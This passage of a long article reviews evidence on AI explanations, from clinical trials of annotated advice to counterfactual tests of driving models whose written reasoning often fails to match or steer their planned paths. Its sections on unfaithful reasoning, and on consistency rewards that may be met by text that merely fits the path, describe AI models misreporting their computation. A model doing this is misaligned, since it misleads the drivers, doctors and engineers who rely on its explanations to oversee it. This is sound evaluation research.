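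Both groups detected 90.4 percent of the disease, so the explanations did not help radiologists find more of it. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate with the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, so that share must have risen from about 68 to about 77 percent. The explanations probably helped radiologists dismiss false alarms by showing what had triggered them, and false alarms are one kind of error that explanations are meant to help catch.

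Other favourable studies compare explained advice with no advice, so they mix the effect of the explanation with that of the model's answer. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* the same year. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right 80 percent of the time.

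Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise the accuracy of a reader who is right 70 percent of the time alone to 81 percent. But this figure covers only correct advice, and readers would probably have improved with a correct prediction alone. The direct comparison with unannotated predictions was of usefulness ratings, which were slightly higher with annotations. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for using annotated AI to find bleeds than for the claim that annotations expose the AI's errors.

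In the same trial, underreliance reduced performance more than overreliance did. Doctors often rejected correct advice on difficult scans and missed bleeds as a result. If annotations lead them to accept such advice, patients benefit. With an AI that is right on 80 percent of scans, doctors have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice, but a less accurate AI would shift the balance towards overreliance.

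Less specialised doctors may gain the most from annotations. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that internal and emergency physicians in a study led by Susanne Gaube read chest X-rays significantly better after receiving annotated advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the benefits and risks of explanations varied with the user's expertise in a study of skin disease led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Less expert users have more to gain from good advice, but they are also less able to recognise a faulty explanation.

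Some experiments don't test whether people can recognize wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more willing to agree with it will improve their accuracy, including an explanation with no connection to the model.

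*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment that separated the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. The 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a saliency map. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

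He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, found a similar pattern for treatment. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from those chosen by three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was again not statistically significant. The clinicians also saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may have contributed to the improvements.

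### Ratings of trust and usefulness

The eight clinicians' confidence rose more clearly than their accuracy, from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the explanation. Many studies of explanations measure only such ratings. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that in four of seven medical imaging studies, explanations increased trust. Higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and these studies did not show that trust rose more for correct advice than for wrong advice.

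In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five displays that could accompany an AI's outlines of anatomy during pituitary surgery. Saliency maps had the lowest average score, 3.62 out of 5, and maps of the AI's certainty had the highest, 4.18. The gap between these two was widest on the question of whether the display showed how accurate the prediction was, where saliency maps scored 3.53 and certainty maps 4.32.

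A score of 3.62 is above the middle of the scale, and the saliency maps' scores did not differ significantly from those of two other displays, which used similar training images. The surgeons rated illustrations that the researchers had drawn over a single still from an operation. No model produced the maps or the certainty values, so the survey can show which idea appealed to surgeons but not which display would help them avoid an artery. A certainty map can also mislead, because a model may assign high certainty to a wrong prediction.

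### Drivers and passengers

Drivers and passengers can check an explanation against the road, but they have only seconds to do it. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Before the car braked, some heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. People who heard only the action drove poorly afterwards. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the messages more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, so drivers' preferences were a poor guide to safety in this study.

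In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested 32 people in a driving simulator and found that they trusted the car more when explanations came before it acted than when they came afterwards or not at all. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ.

In both experiments the explanations were true. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) also tested wrong explanations in *What Did My Car Say?*, with 232 people who watched simulated drives. Errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with its explanations. Participants also rated the car's driving as worse, although it drove identically in every condition. The effects were larger when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous.

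Passengers may therefore underrely on a car, rejecting it even though it drives well, because its explanations are poor. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect from an experiment with 39 people in a virtual-reality car. Specific explanations made passengers feel safer when the car perceived its surroundings almost without error. When the car made perceptual errors, specific explanations revealed them and passengers became more anxious. That anxiety was justified, but a designer trying to minimise it would have a reason to make the explanations vaguer.

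Passengers could notice the errors in these experiments, such as a stated reason that did not match the scene, but an unfaithful explanation can match the scene. If the car that brakes only for pedestrians on painted stripes announces "pedestrian ahead" at a crossing, the passenger sees a pedestrian and has no reason to doubt the explanation. The passenger would then trust the car more and be less prepared to take over on a street without stripes. Simulator studies with scripted messages cannot measure this danger because the messages do not come from a driving model. Researchers have instead tested CW-Net, a driving model that plans through named concepts, on real roads and in an online study.

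### A large difference in a small experiment

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked university students to choose the missing panel of a pattern in each of ten visual puzzles. An AI suggested an answer to every puzzle and was wrong on four. Students who also read a fluent explanation from a language model corrected 16.2 percent of the wrong suggestions, while students who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option corrected 37.5 percent. These figures may be weaker evidence about doctors and drivers than they look, because the participants were students solving puzzles.

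Each group of 20 students had 80 chances to correct an error. The percentages correspond to 13 corrections in one group and 30 in the other. If all 160 answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 400 experiments. But one student's answers are not independent, since someone who distrusts the AI on one puzzle will probably distrust it on the next. Cohen and colleagues therefore compared the students' individual correction rates across all four types of AI support and found no statistically significant difference ($p=0.055$).

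The result is weak evidence that some types of support were better than others. If they were all equally good, differences as large as those observed would still appear in 5.5 percent of such experiments, just above the usual threshold of 5 percent. Quoting only the best and worst of the four groups makes that evidence look stronger than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made the suggestions that came with explanations, while a network trained on such puzzles made those that came with probabilities, so some of the gap may come from which puzzles each model got wrong.

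To correct an error, students also had to find the right answer, and students working alone solved only 24.6 percent of the puzzles, so a student could suspect the AI was wrong and still fail to correct it. Overall accuracy was about 57 percent with explanations and 60.5 percent with probabilities. This gap was much smaller than the gap in correction rates because students with explanations accepted more of the correct suggestions.

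The ranking reversed when Cohen and colleagues tested 80 new participants on logic questions from the US law school admission test. Those who read explanations from ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5 percent of its errors, compared with 35.0 percent for those shown probabilities and 27.5 percent for those shown only the answer. They were also the only group more accurate than the AI alone, at 72.5 percent against 60 percent. The advantage in accuracy is large and statistically clear. The evidence on correction rates is harder to assess because the paper prints the same test statistic for them as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying error.

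The reason for the reversal is uncertain, because the models, the explanations and the probabilities all changed along with the task. Verbal explanations may suit verbal problems, since a reader can check an argument against the text of the question. Neither the puzzles nor the logic questions establish whether doctors should see probabilities or read explanations.

Another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments shows more directly that explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 percent alone to 49.8 percent after the AI's answer, and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the explanation left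 accuracy at 34 percent.

### Why few experiments vary faithfulness

To measure the harm of an unfaithful explanation, researchers would have to give two groups the same advice from the same model, with explanations that are equally plausible but differ in how accurately they describe the model's computation. Very few experiments do this. Most compare an explanation with no explanation, or one format with another, so they measure the effect of an explanation's presence or format rather than its accuracy.

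It is hard to test how an explanation's faithfulness affects users, because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary black box and many experiments involve no model. Radiologists wrote the advice and drew the boxes for the 220 physicians, and Khan and colleagues painted the surgeons' saliency maps. Such explanations cannot be faithful or unfaithful, because no computation lies behind them. Simulated advice lets researchers control exactly how often the advice is wrong, but they cannot use it to study faithfulness.

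Studies that vary the quality of explanations usually vary their medical correctness. For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), three experienced radiologists judged an AI's advice and explanations on chest X-rays. The researchers then selected 80 cases and sorted the explanations into four types.

| Medical correctness of the explanation | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | Revealing | Confusing |
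| At or above the median | Misleading | Convincing |

This classification is suited to judging whether an explanation leads a doctor towards the right decision, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses pneumonia because it has detected a hospital's tag on the X-ray. A faithful explanation that cited the tag would count as confusing, while an unfaithful one that cited a cloudy lung would count as convincing, even though it hides a fault that could harm the next patient.

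He and colleagues gave their eight clinicians faulty explanations of insulin doses in ten further cases, without telling them. They shuffled the features and their contributions, so that a number belonging to one feature appeared beside another. The researchers scored the benefit of explanations by combining accuracy and confidence. With the faulty explanations, that benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm. Junior doctors were the most vulnerable. The size of the effect is very uncertain with only eight people and ten cases, but the experiment shows that clinicians can take in an explanation's content and be misled by it.

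The shuffled explanations were also medically implausible, since experts had checked that none of them fitted even a rare clinical situation, so either property might have caused the harm. The normal explanations were an imperfect standard of faithfulness too, because He and colleagues had fitted them with penalties for contradicting medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen after the lunchtime insulin was halved. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense, and the penalty changed it into a reason to raise the dose. The penalty changed only the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model really did respond the wrong way, the corrected explanation hid a dangerous error from the doctor.

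The bail-decision experiment described earlier compared a model's true rules with surrogates that misdescribed them, and it is direct evidence that unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust a model without justification. But it measured people's willingness to deploy the model, not whether they caught its errors on individual cases.

A medical version could use a model trained to rely on a hospital tag. On X-rays where the tag leads the model to a wrong diagnosis, one group of doctors would see a heatmap that marks the tag, a second would see an unfaithful heatmap that marks the lungs, and a third would see only the diagnosis. The difference between the first two groups would measure the harm of the unfaithful heatmap. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that this difference could be small, because many doctors may follow the model's diagnosis even when the heatmap marks the tag.

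## Tests of the explanations that driving models give

Researchers who have a copy of a driving model can test its explanation of a decision. They rewrite the explanation, or erase the object it names from the camera images, and check whether the planned path changes as the explanation implies. A passenger can only compare the car's stated reason with the road, and can't change the reason to see whether the car would still brake.

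### Attention maps and early written explanations

The first tests of this kind predate driving models that produce written explanations. Jinkyu Kim and John Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from camera images. The network gave each region an attention weight, and a map of the weights served as the explanation. Kim and Canny warned that some highlighted regions influence the steering and others do not. They therefore removed the highlighted regions one at a time, reran the network each time, and kept on the map only the regions whose removal changed the steering.

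A year later Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, paired the controller, the network that chose the car's speed and course, with a second network that wrote sentences about what the car was doing and why. They compared two ways of training the second network. In one, it learned to explain the video without any link to the controller, and they called the results rationalisations. In the other, training pushed it to attend to the same image regions as the controller, so that its sentences would concern things that influenced the controller.

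An explanation can draw on the same image regions as the controller and still misstate what the controller responded to. The controller might respond to the brake lights of the car ahead while the sentence cites that car's turn signal. The training sentences also came from people who watched recordings of human drivers, so they gave plausible reasons for a human's driving and could not describe what the controller computed.

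### How newer models turn images into text and a path

A driving vision-language-action model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent positions and speeds, and often a route instruction such as "turn left". A vision-language model converts the images and words into tokens and writes its reasoning about the scene before a planner produces the trajectory. In Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, the trajectory is 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds. The reasoning is a single sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", a format that *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on its predecessor, calls a chain of causation.

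If $x$ stands for the images and the other inputs, $c$ for the text and $a$ for the trajectory, the model works in two steps:

$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad a\sim p(a\mid c,x).$$

The inputs $x$ appear in both steps, so the planner can use the text, work directly from the images and the car's recent motion, or do both. The design affects how easily the text can influence the path, as *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes.

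| Model | Text it writes | How the text can reach the planner |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Reasoning in several steps | One network writes the text and then chooses movements from a fixed list, with the text still in its input |
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 | One sentence | A separate planner reads the language model's stored internal values, including those for the sentence |
| ORION | Questions and answers about the scene | A separate planner reads the values of one special planning token, and never the words themselves |
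| OmniDrive | Answers about the scene | It can't, because the planner does not take the text as input |

If OmniDrive's text correctly reports what the model computes, that is a coincidence of training. In the other models, the wiring allows the text to influence the driving, but only an experiment can show how much it does. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 130 methods in the NVIDIA paper *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* and found that language is the easiest form of reasoning for people to inspect and the one most loosely connected to action. Some newer systems instead reason in predicted images or in internal values that nobody can read.

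### Rewriting the explanation

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, ran the most direct test in October 2026, on AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models. They let each model write its text for a scene, edited the text, and had the model plan from the edited version, keeping the images, recent motion and random seed the same. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, both public datasets.

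Three of the edits changed the meaning. In the first, a language model reversed the decision "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". In the second, a template negated the decision, so a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian became a statement that the path was clear. The third inserted a decision from another scene. Two other edits removed the meaning, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with dots of the same length.

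A network may react to any unfamiliar wording, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had the model plan from a paraphrase and subtracted the paraphrase's effect. If $D$ is the distance between two trajectories and $a_{\text{self}}$ is the one planned from the model's own text, the effect of edit $T$ is

$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{self}}).$$

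They compared this with the effect of blanking the cameras. Suppose reversing a sentence's meaning moves the path by 0.9 metres on average, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, and blanking the cameras moves it by 3 metres. The reversed meaning then accounts for the 0.6-metre difference between the first two, or 20 percent of the blanking effect. The table gives the real results on this scale, calculated from the average distances that Manalu and colleagues report.

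| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 16.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% |
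| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text to be present, but its content matters little. Giving ORION the opposite instruction had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the sentence changed the path no more than rewording it did, while each of the three changes of meaning had a clear effect. Perhaps a correct sentence repeats what the planner already gets from the images, so removing it makes no difference, whereas a sentence that contradicts the images changes the path.

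The largest effect of changed meaning, 19.46 percent before rounding, is hard to interpret because it is measured against the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme change. Without camera images, the model may plan almost any path, and the further that path strays, the smaller every other effect looks by comparison. The rewritten decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.1 metres, which is more than half the width of many lanes.

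It would be fairer to compare the change in the path with the change that the new sentence implies. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops after about 17 metres. A planner that followed a change from "keep speed" to "stop" would therefore move the endpoint by 47 metres, while one that followed a reversed nudge might move it by only one or two. An average over both kinds of edit cannot show whether the model followed any of them. The distances also have no direction, so a path that shifted the wrong way would count as a response. Tang and colleagues recommend judging such tests at the text's level of detail, for instance by whether the car yields, without expecting each position to match.

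### Conflicting results on Alpamayo

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much Alpamayo 1.5's text affects its planned path. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, cite *VLADriveBench* (2026) for the finding that editing the text changes the path. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no effect when they replaced the text in a scene where the car accelerates through a green light. The five replacements included an order to brake for a red light and orders to turn left and right, but the planned paths lay on top of one another.

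Chembu and colleagues also hid the camera images and the car's recent motion, leaving the text as the only description of the scene, and the paths still did not diverge. They conclude that the planner never uses the text. But the lack of difference could also mean that the replaced text did not reach the planner in their set-up. Chembu and colleagues tested only one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues found an effect across hundreds of scenes.

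In their own experiment, Seo and Joa avoided replacement text altogether. Alpamayo 1.5's planner starts with random noise and refines it into a path in several small steps. At each step Seo and Joa computed the planner's adjustment twice, once with the text's stored values and once with those values removed, and combined the two:

$$v=v_{\text{without}}+w\,(v_{\text{with}}-v_{\text{without}}).$$

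Setting $w=1$ gives the original model, $w=0$ removes the text, and values in between weaken its influence. The table shows results from a simulator built from recorded drives. In the first test, the error is a weighted distance between the planned path and the recorded one, over 358 scenes. In the second, the model drove 300 scenes and passed a scene if it caused no collision and stayed on the road.

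| Influence of the text | Error of the planned path | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($w=0$) | 1.13 | 243 of 300 | 21 |
| Half ($w=0.5$) | 1.05 | 254 of 300 | 10 |
| Full ($w=1$) | 1.17 | 252 of 300 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step by a trained controller | 0.98 | 262 of 300 | 7 |

The planner uses the text, since changing the text's weight changes the paths. It is less clear that the text helps. The planned paths were slightly closer to the recorded drives without the text, but the car passed nine more scenes with it. The car drove each scene only once per setting, so this gap is weak evidence of a benefit. A controller that often reduced the text's weight gave the best results. In one scene, the text called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the original model followed it.

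That scene shows that a text can influence the planned path and still misdescribe the road. According to Seo and Joa, *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) found that fewer than half of one driving model's texts matched the scene. Such mismatches are failures of what Tang and colleagues call grounding, the agreement between the text and the world. They don't show whether the planner relied on the text.

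Observation without intervention is weaker evidence that a model's text steers its planner. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests driving models on disturbed camera images and uses the consistency of their text as a proxy for the accuracy of their paths. Consistency and accuracy might be correlated because the text steers the planner, but a severe disturbance could also disrupt the text and the planner separately.

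### Removing the object that the explanation names

If a model writes that it is steering around a truck, erasing the truck from the camera images should change both the explanation and the planned path. Manalu and colleagues tested this on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They located the object named in each explanation, outlined it in every relevant camera frame, and used an image-editing model to replace it with background. Five people rated samples from three editing methods, and the chosen method averaged 4.61 out of 5 for realism and clean removal. The researchers discarded edits that left traces, such as the red glare of an erased truck's tail lights. The remaining set had 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

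The new texts consistently stopped mentioning the missing object. This is good evidence that the models' texts depend on the images, and not only on what usually happens on such roads. But the paths did not always match the new texts.

In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side" of its lane. When the truck was removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right. The two planned paths were approximately the same, so at least one of the explanations misdescribed what the car was about to do. An engineer who read only the explanations would believe that removing the truck had reversed the manoeuvre.

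The scene doesn't show what the planner used instead. The researchers changed the images but kept the record of the car's recent motion, which came from a drive where the truck was present. If the car had already begun to move right, a planner that extends recent motion would continue right whether or not the truck was in the images. The planner might also have responded to something else in the images, such as the line of the road. Replacing the recent motion with that of a car driving straight, and then restoring the truck, would help separate these possibilities. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the pairs by hand but do not report how often text and path disagreed, so the scene shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is.

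### Stated and actual direction

The third KAIST test needed no editing. Manalu and colleagues selected the scenes in which a model's text specified a move to the left or right, and checked which side the planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not given |
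| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

For the Alpamayo models, the text predicted which side the path would take only about as well as chance. AutoVLA's path nearly always went in the direction given in its text, even though rewriting the text barely changed the path. The text can describe the path accurately without affecting it because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with its images. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both take that direction from it, and they will agree even if neither affects the other.

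The low scores for Alpamayo may partly reflect the measure. Suppose a road bends to the right with a radius of 200 metres. After 60 metres, it lies about 9 metres to the right of the car's original heading. If the model's explanation is that the car will nudge left, and the car moves 1 metre left within its lane, it still ends 8 metres to the right of that heading. The test counts this as a contradiction if it measures sideways position from the original heading. On a straight road, a car can swing around a parked truck and be back in the middle of its lane when the 6.4 seconds are over, so its endpoint does not show the manoeuvre. If most of a model's statements concern such nudges, the endpoint mainly reflects the shape of the road, and agreement will be near 50 percent even if the statements are accurate.

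Alpamayo's sentences in the published examples describe nudges, whereas the 7-metre gap between AutoVLA's endpoints suggests that many of its statements concern turns at junctions. The comparison is therefore unfair to Alpamayo. A better test would measure the car's distance from the centre of the lane as it passes the obstacle. The truck scene still shows that some of the disagreement is real, because it compares two paths on the same road.

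### Planning from the car's own recent motion

An earlier study identified one source of information that a planner can use instead of its reasoning. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning and trained several models on it, withholding some of the information each time. The models received the car's speed, recent positions and route as text. The table gives their planning scores out of 100 over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the plan with what a human driver did, and the closed-loop score comes from driving the plan in a simulator.

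| Information and reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, car's state and route, written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, car's state and route, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Car's state and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Song and colleagues found that a model with no visual input and no written reasoning planned as well as a model with both. When they replaced the decision in the reasoning of the model that wrote it with an incompatible one from another scene, that model's open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

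They then mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right, but kept the images and the car's current state unchanged. The model with the most training in reasoning wrote a correct argument for turning left but planned a right turn. The researchers found this contradiction in every sample they tested. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, also described the road correctly but planned from the false information about the car's motion.

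A safety driver who read the reasoning in the mirrored case would have good reason to trust the car, because the text matched the road. A working car would rarely receive a mirrored history, but a smaller error had a similar effect. When the researchers added a false sideways speed equal to 10 percent of the car's real speed, the end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as it would have if the model had treated the false speed as real.

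These models learned from data that favoured the shortcut. Over three seconds, most cars continue much as they were going, so recent motion predicts their path well, and training gave little reward for using anything else. The models in the KAIST study also receive the car's recent motion, but blanking their cameras moved their paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, so they do use the camera images.

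### Training models to be consistent

Chembu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's training of Alpamayo 1.5 included a reward for agreement between the model's text and its path. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 has the same design but learned only from examples, without such rewards. In the editing test, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, while Alpamayo-R1 responded mainly to one. We would expect this difference if rewarding agreement worked, though other parts of the reward may also have contributed.

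Foutter, Cercola and colleagues argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) that a reward for agreement between text and path is too weak. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning. Text that helps only by giving the model more computation before it plans would be functional but not faithful.

Their definition of faithfulness is causal. Let the reasoning consist of steps $z_1,\dots,z_K$, such as a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and let $o$ be the images and other observations. If someone overwrites step $k$ with $z_k'$, a faithful model must satisfy

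$$p\bigl(a\mid do(z_k=z_k'),\,o,\,z_{<k}\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}\sim p(\cdot\mid z_k')}\bigl[p(a\mid z_K)\bigr].$$

The left side is the distribution of paths after the change. On the right side, the new step determines the later steps, and the last step alone determines the path. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must therefore produce a right turn, even though the images showed that the car should stay in its lane.

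The condition is very strict, because it bars the planner from using the images directly. The words "turn right" do not give the position of the kerb, so a planner that used only those words could not steer around it. A workable version would require the text to determine the type of manoeuvre but let the planner take exact positions from the images. The editing tests could check that version if they recorded whether each path carried out the new decision.

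Foutter and colleagues tested whether better driving comes with better reasoning by comparing Alpamayo's text and planned paths on 200 samples before and after reward-based training. An annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later model often planned a better path even when its text had not changed or had become worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the text had also improved. The researchers call the relationship inconclusive, and 200 samples spread over several categories are too few to settle it.

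They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links: whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the critic's training data, and its labels matched the majority view of four human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of examples, depending on the link. The researchers used Pinocchio's output as a reward while training their own driving model, and tested that model on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

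| Training | Responses that passed all five checks | Average error of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency (Pinocchio) | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The reward raised consistency by 18 percentage points over training for accurate paths alone, and path error rose by about 4 percent. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also rated the final consistency, so part of the gain may come from the driving model learning what Gemini tends to rate as consistent.

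Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it in both text and path in about five scenes (7.6 percent), compared with about three (4.6 percent) for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement. More importantly, every model failed in more than 90 percent of the scenes.

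Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing all five checks does not prove that the explanation describes the model's computation. A model can write a perfectly consistent text and still compute its path without using that text. Training can satisfy the critic either by making the path follow the text or by making the text describe the path the planner would have chosen anyway. The second would give passengers a more accurate report of the manoeuvre, but the stated reason could still be false. Editing the trained model's text would show which had happened.

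Rewarding consistency may also make a model worse at answering questions about causes. Alpamayo 1.5 correctly answered 36.9 percent of Chembu and colleagues' questions about causes in traffic scenes, while the general-purpose model they treat as its parent scored 70.6 percent. They suspect that the consistency reward tied Alpamayo's language to the explanations that go with ordinary driving. Another driving model, OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 points below its parent. The comparison rests on three models that differ in many ways, and nobody has tested the suspected explanation by retraining Alpamayo without the reward.

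*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) changes the training examples instead of the reward. Usually a person or a language model writes a reason for a drive after watching a recording of it. Here a rule-based planner chooses the path, and a program turns the planner's record of constraints, candidate paths and safety checks into text, so each example contains the true reason for its path. A network trained on these examples could still copy the texts and paths without following the rules that connected them, so it needs the same tests as the other models.

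### What the open models can say about commercial cars

The KAIST researchers could run their tests because the four models' weights are public. Outsiders can't run them on the software in robotaxis or customers' cars, because companies generally keep those models private. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, has published a paper on EMMA, a research model that produces both language and driving plans, but its cars may run a different model. None of the studies described here altered the reasoning of a model that was driving a commercial car.

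The rates measured on open models therefore cannot be applied to private ones. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 gave nearly opposite results in two of the three KAIST tests, and a private model with a different design or training could differ from both. A commercial system may also have a separate safety layer that overrides the planner. Then even an explanation that determined the planned path could misdescribe what the car did.

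The need for evidence does carry over. NVIDIA's promotional material says that Alpamayo explains its decisions "to enable transparency and safety auditing". The truck scene and the mirrored histories show that a model can write a sensible reason that fits the road while its planner does something else, so neither good driving nor sensible text can support such a claim for any model. A manufacturer has the access needed to test the claim. It can overwrite the reasoning in recorded scenes, remove the objects that the reasoning names, replace the record of recent motion, and publish how often the planned manoeuvre changes as the text implies it should.

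## Models built to decide through their explanations

Developers can design a model so that its stated reason is a step in the decision. The simplest way is to use a short formula, such as Model B's 0.1 plus 0.4 for each symptom, which is both the explanation and the calculation. In a driving model built without this constraint, the path may not depend on the text, and engineers can test whether it does by editing the text.

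Images don't come with named features such as fever, so developers can add a concept layer to an image model. This layer calculates a value for each of several named concepts, such as "bone spur", and the model makes its final decision from those values alone.

### Accuracy on tables, X-rays and photographs

Rudin argues that a model people can follow need not be less accurate than a black box, although many researchers assume it must be. Her argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age and test results. When such data are well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

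Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a recidivism score with a secret formula. A three-rule model predicts new arrests equally well using only age and the number of past crimes, which a defendant can check in a minute. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of COMPAS questionnaires contain at least one error.

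Comparisons on a fixed dataset may understate the value of a readable model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on the same data. Because the team could interpret the results, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

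In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues used an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model calculates a term for each feature and for some pairs of features, then adds the terms. (One such pair term, 0.8 × fever × cough, would represent Model A exactly.) The additive model's AUROC was about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, a black box made of many decision trees.

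The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with a history of asthma, a dangerous error that anyone could see by reading the model. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment had reduced their death rate. A black box could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing. In the additive model, the asthma term was part of the calculation, so removing it would remove its effect.

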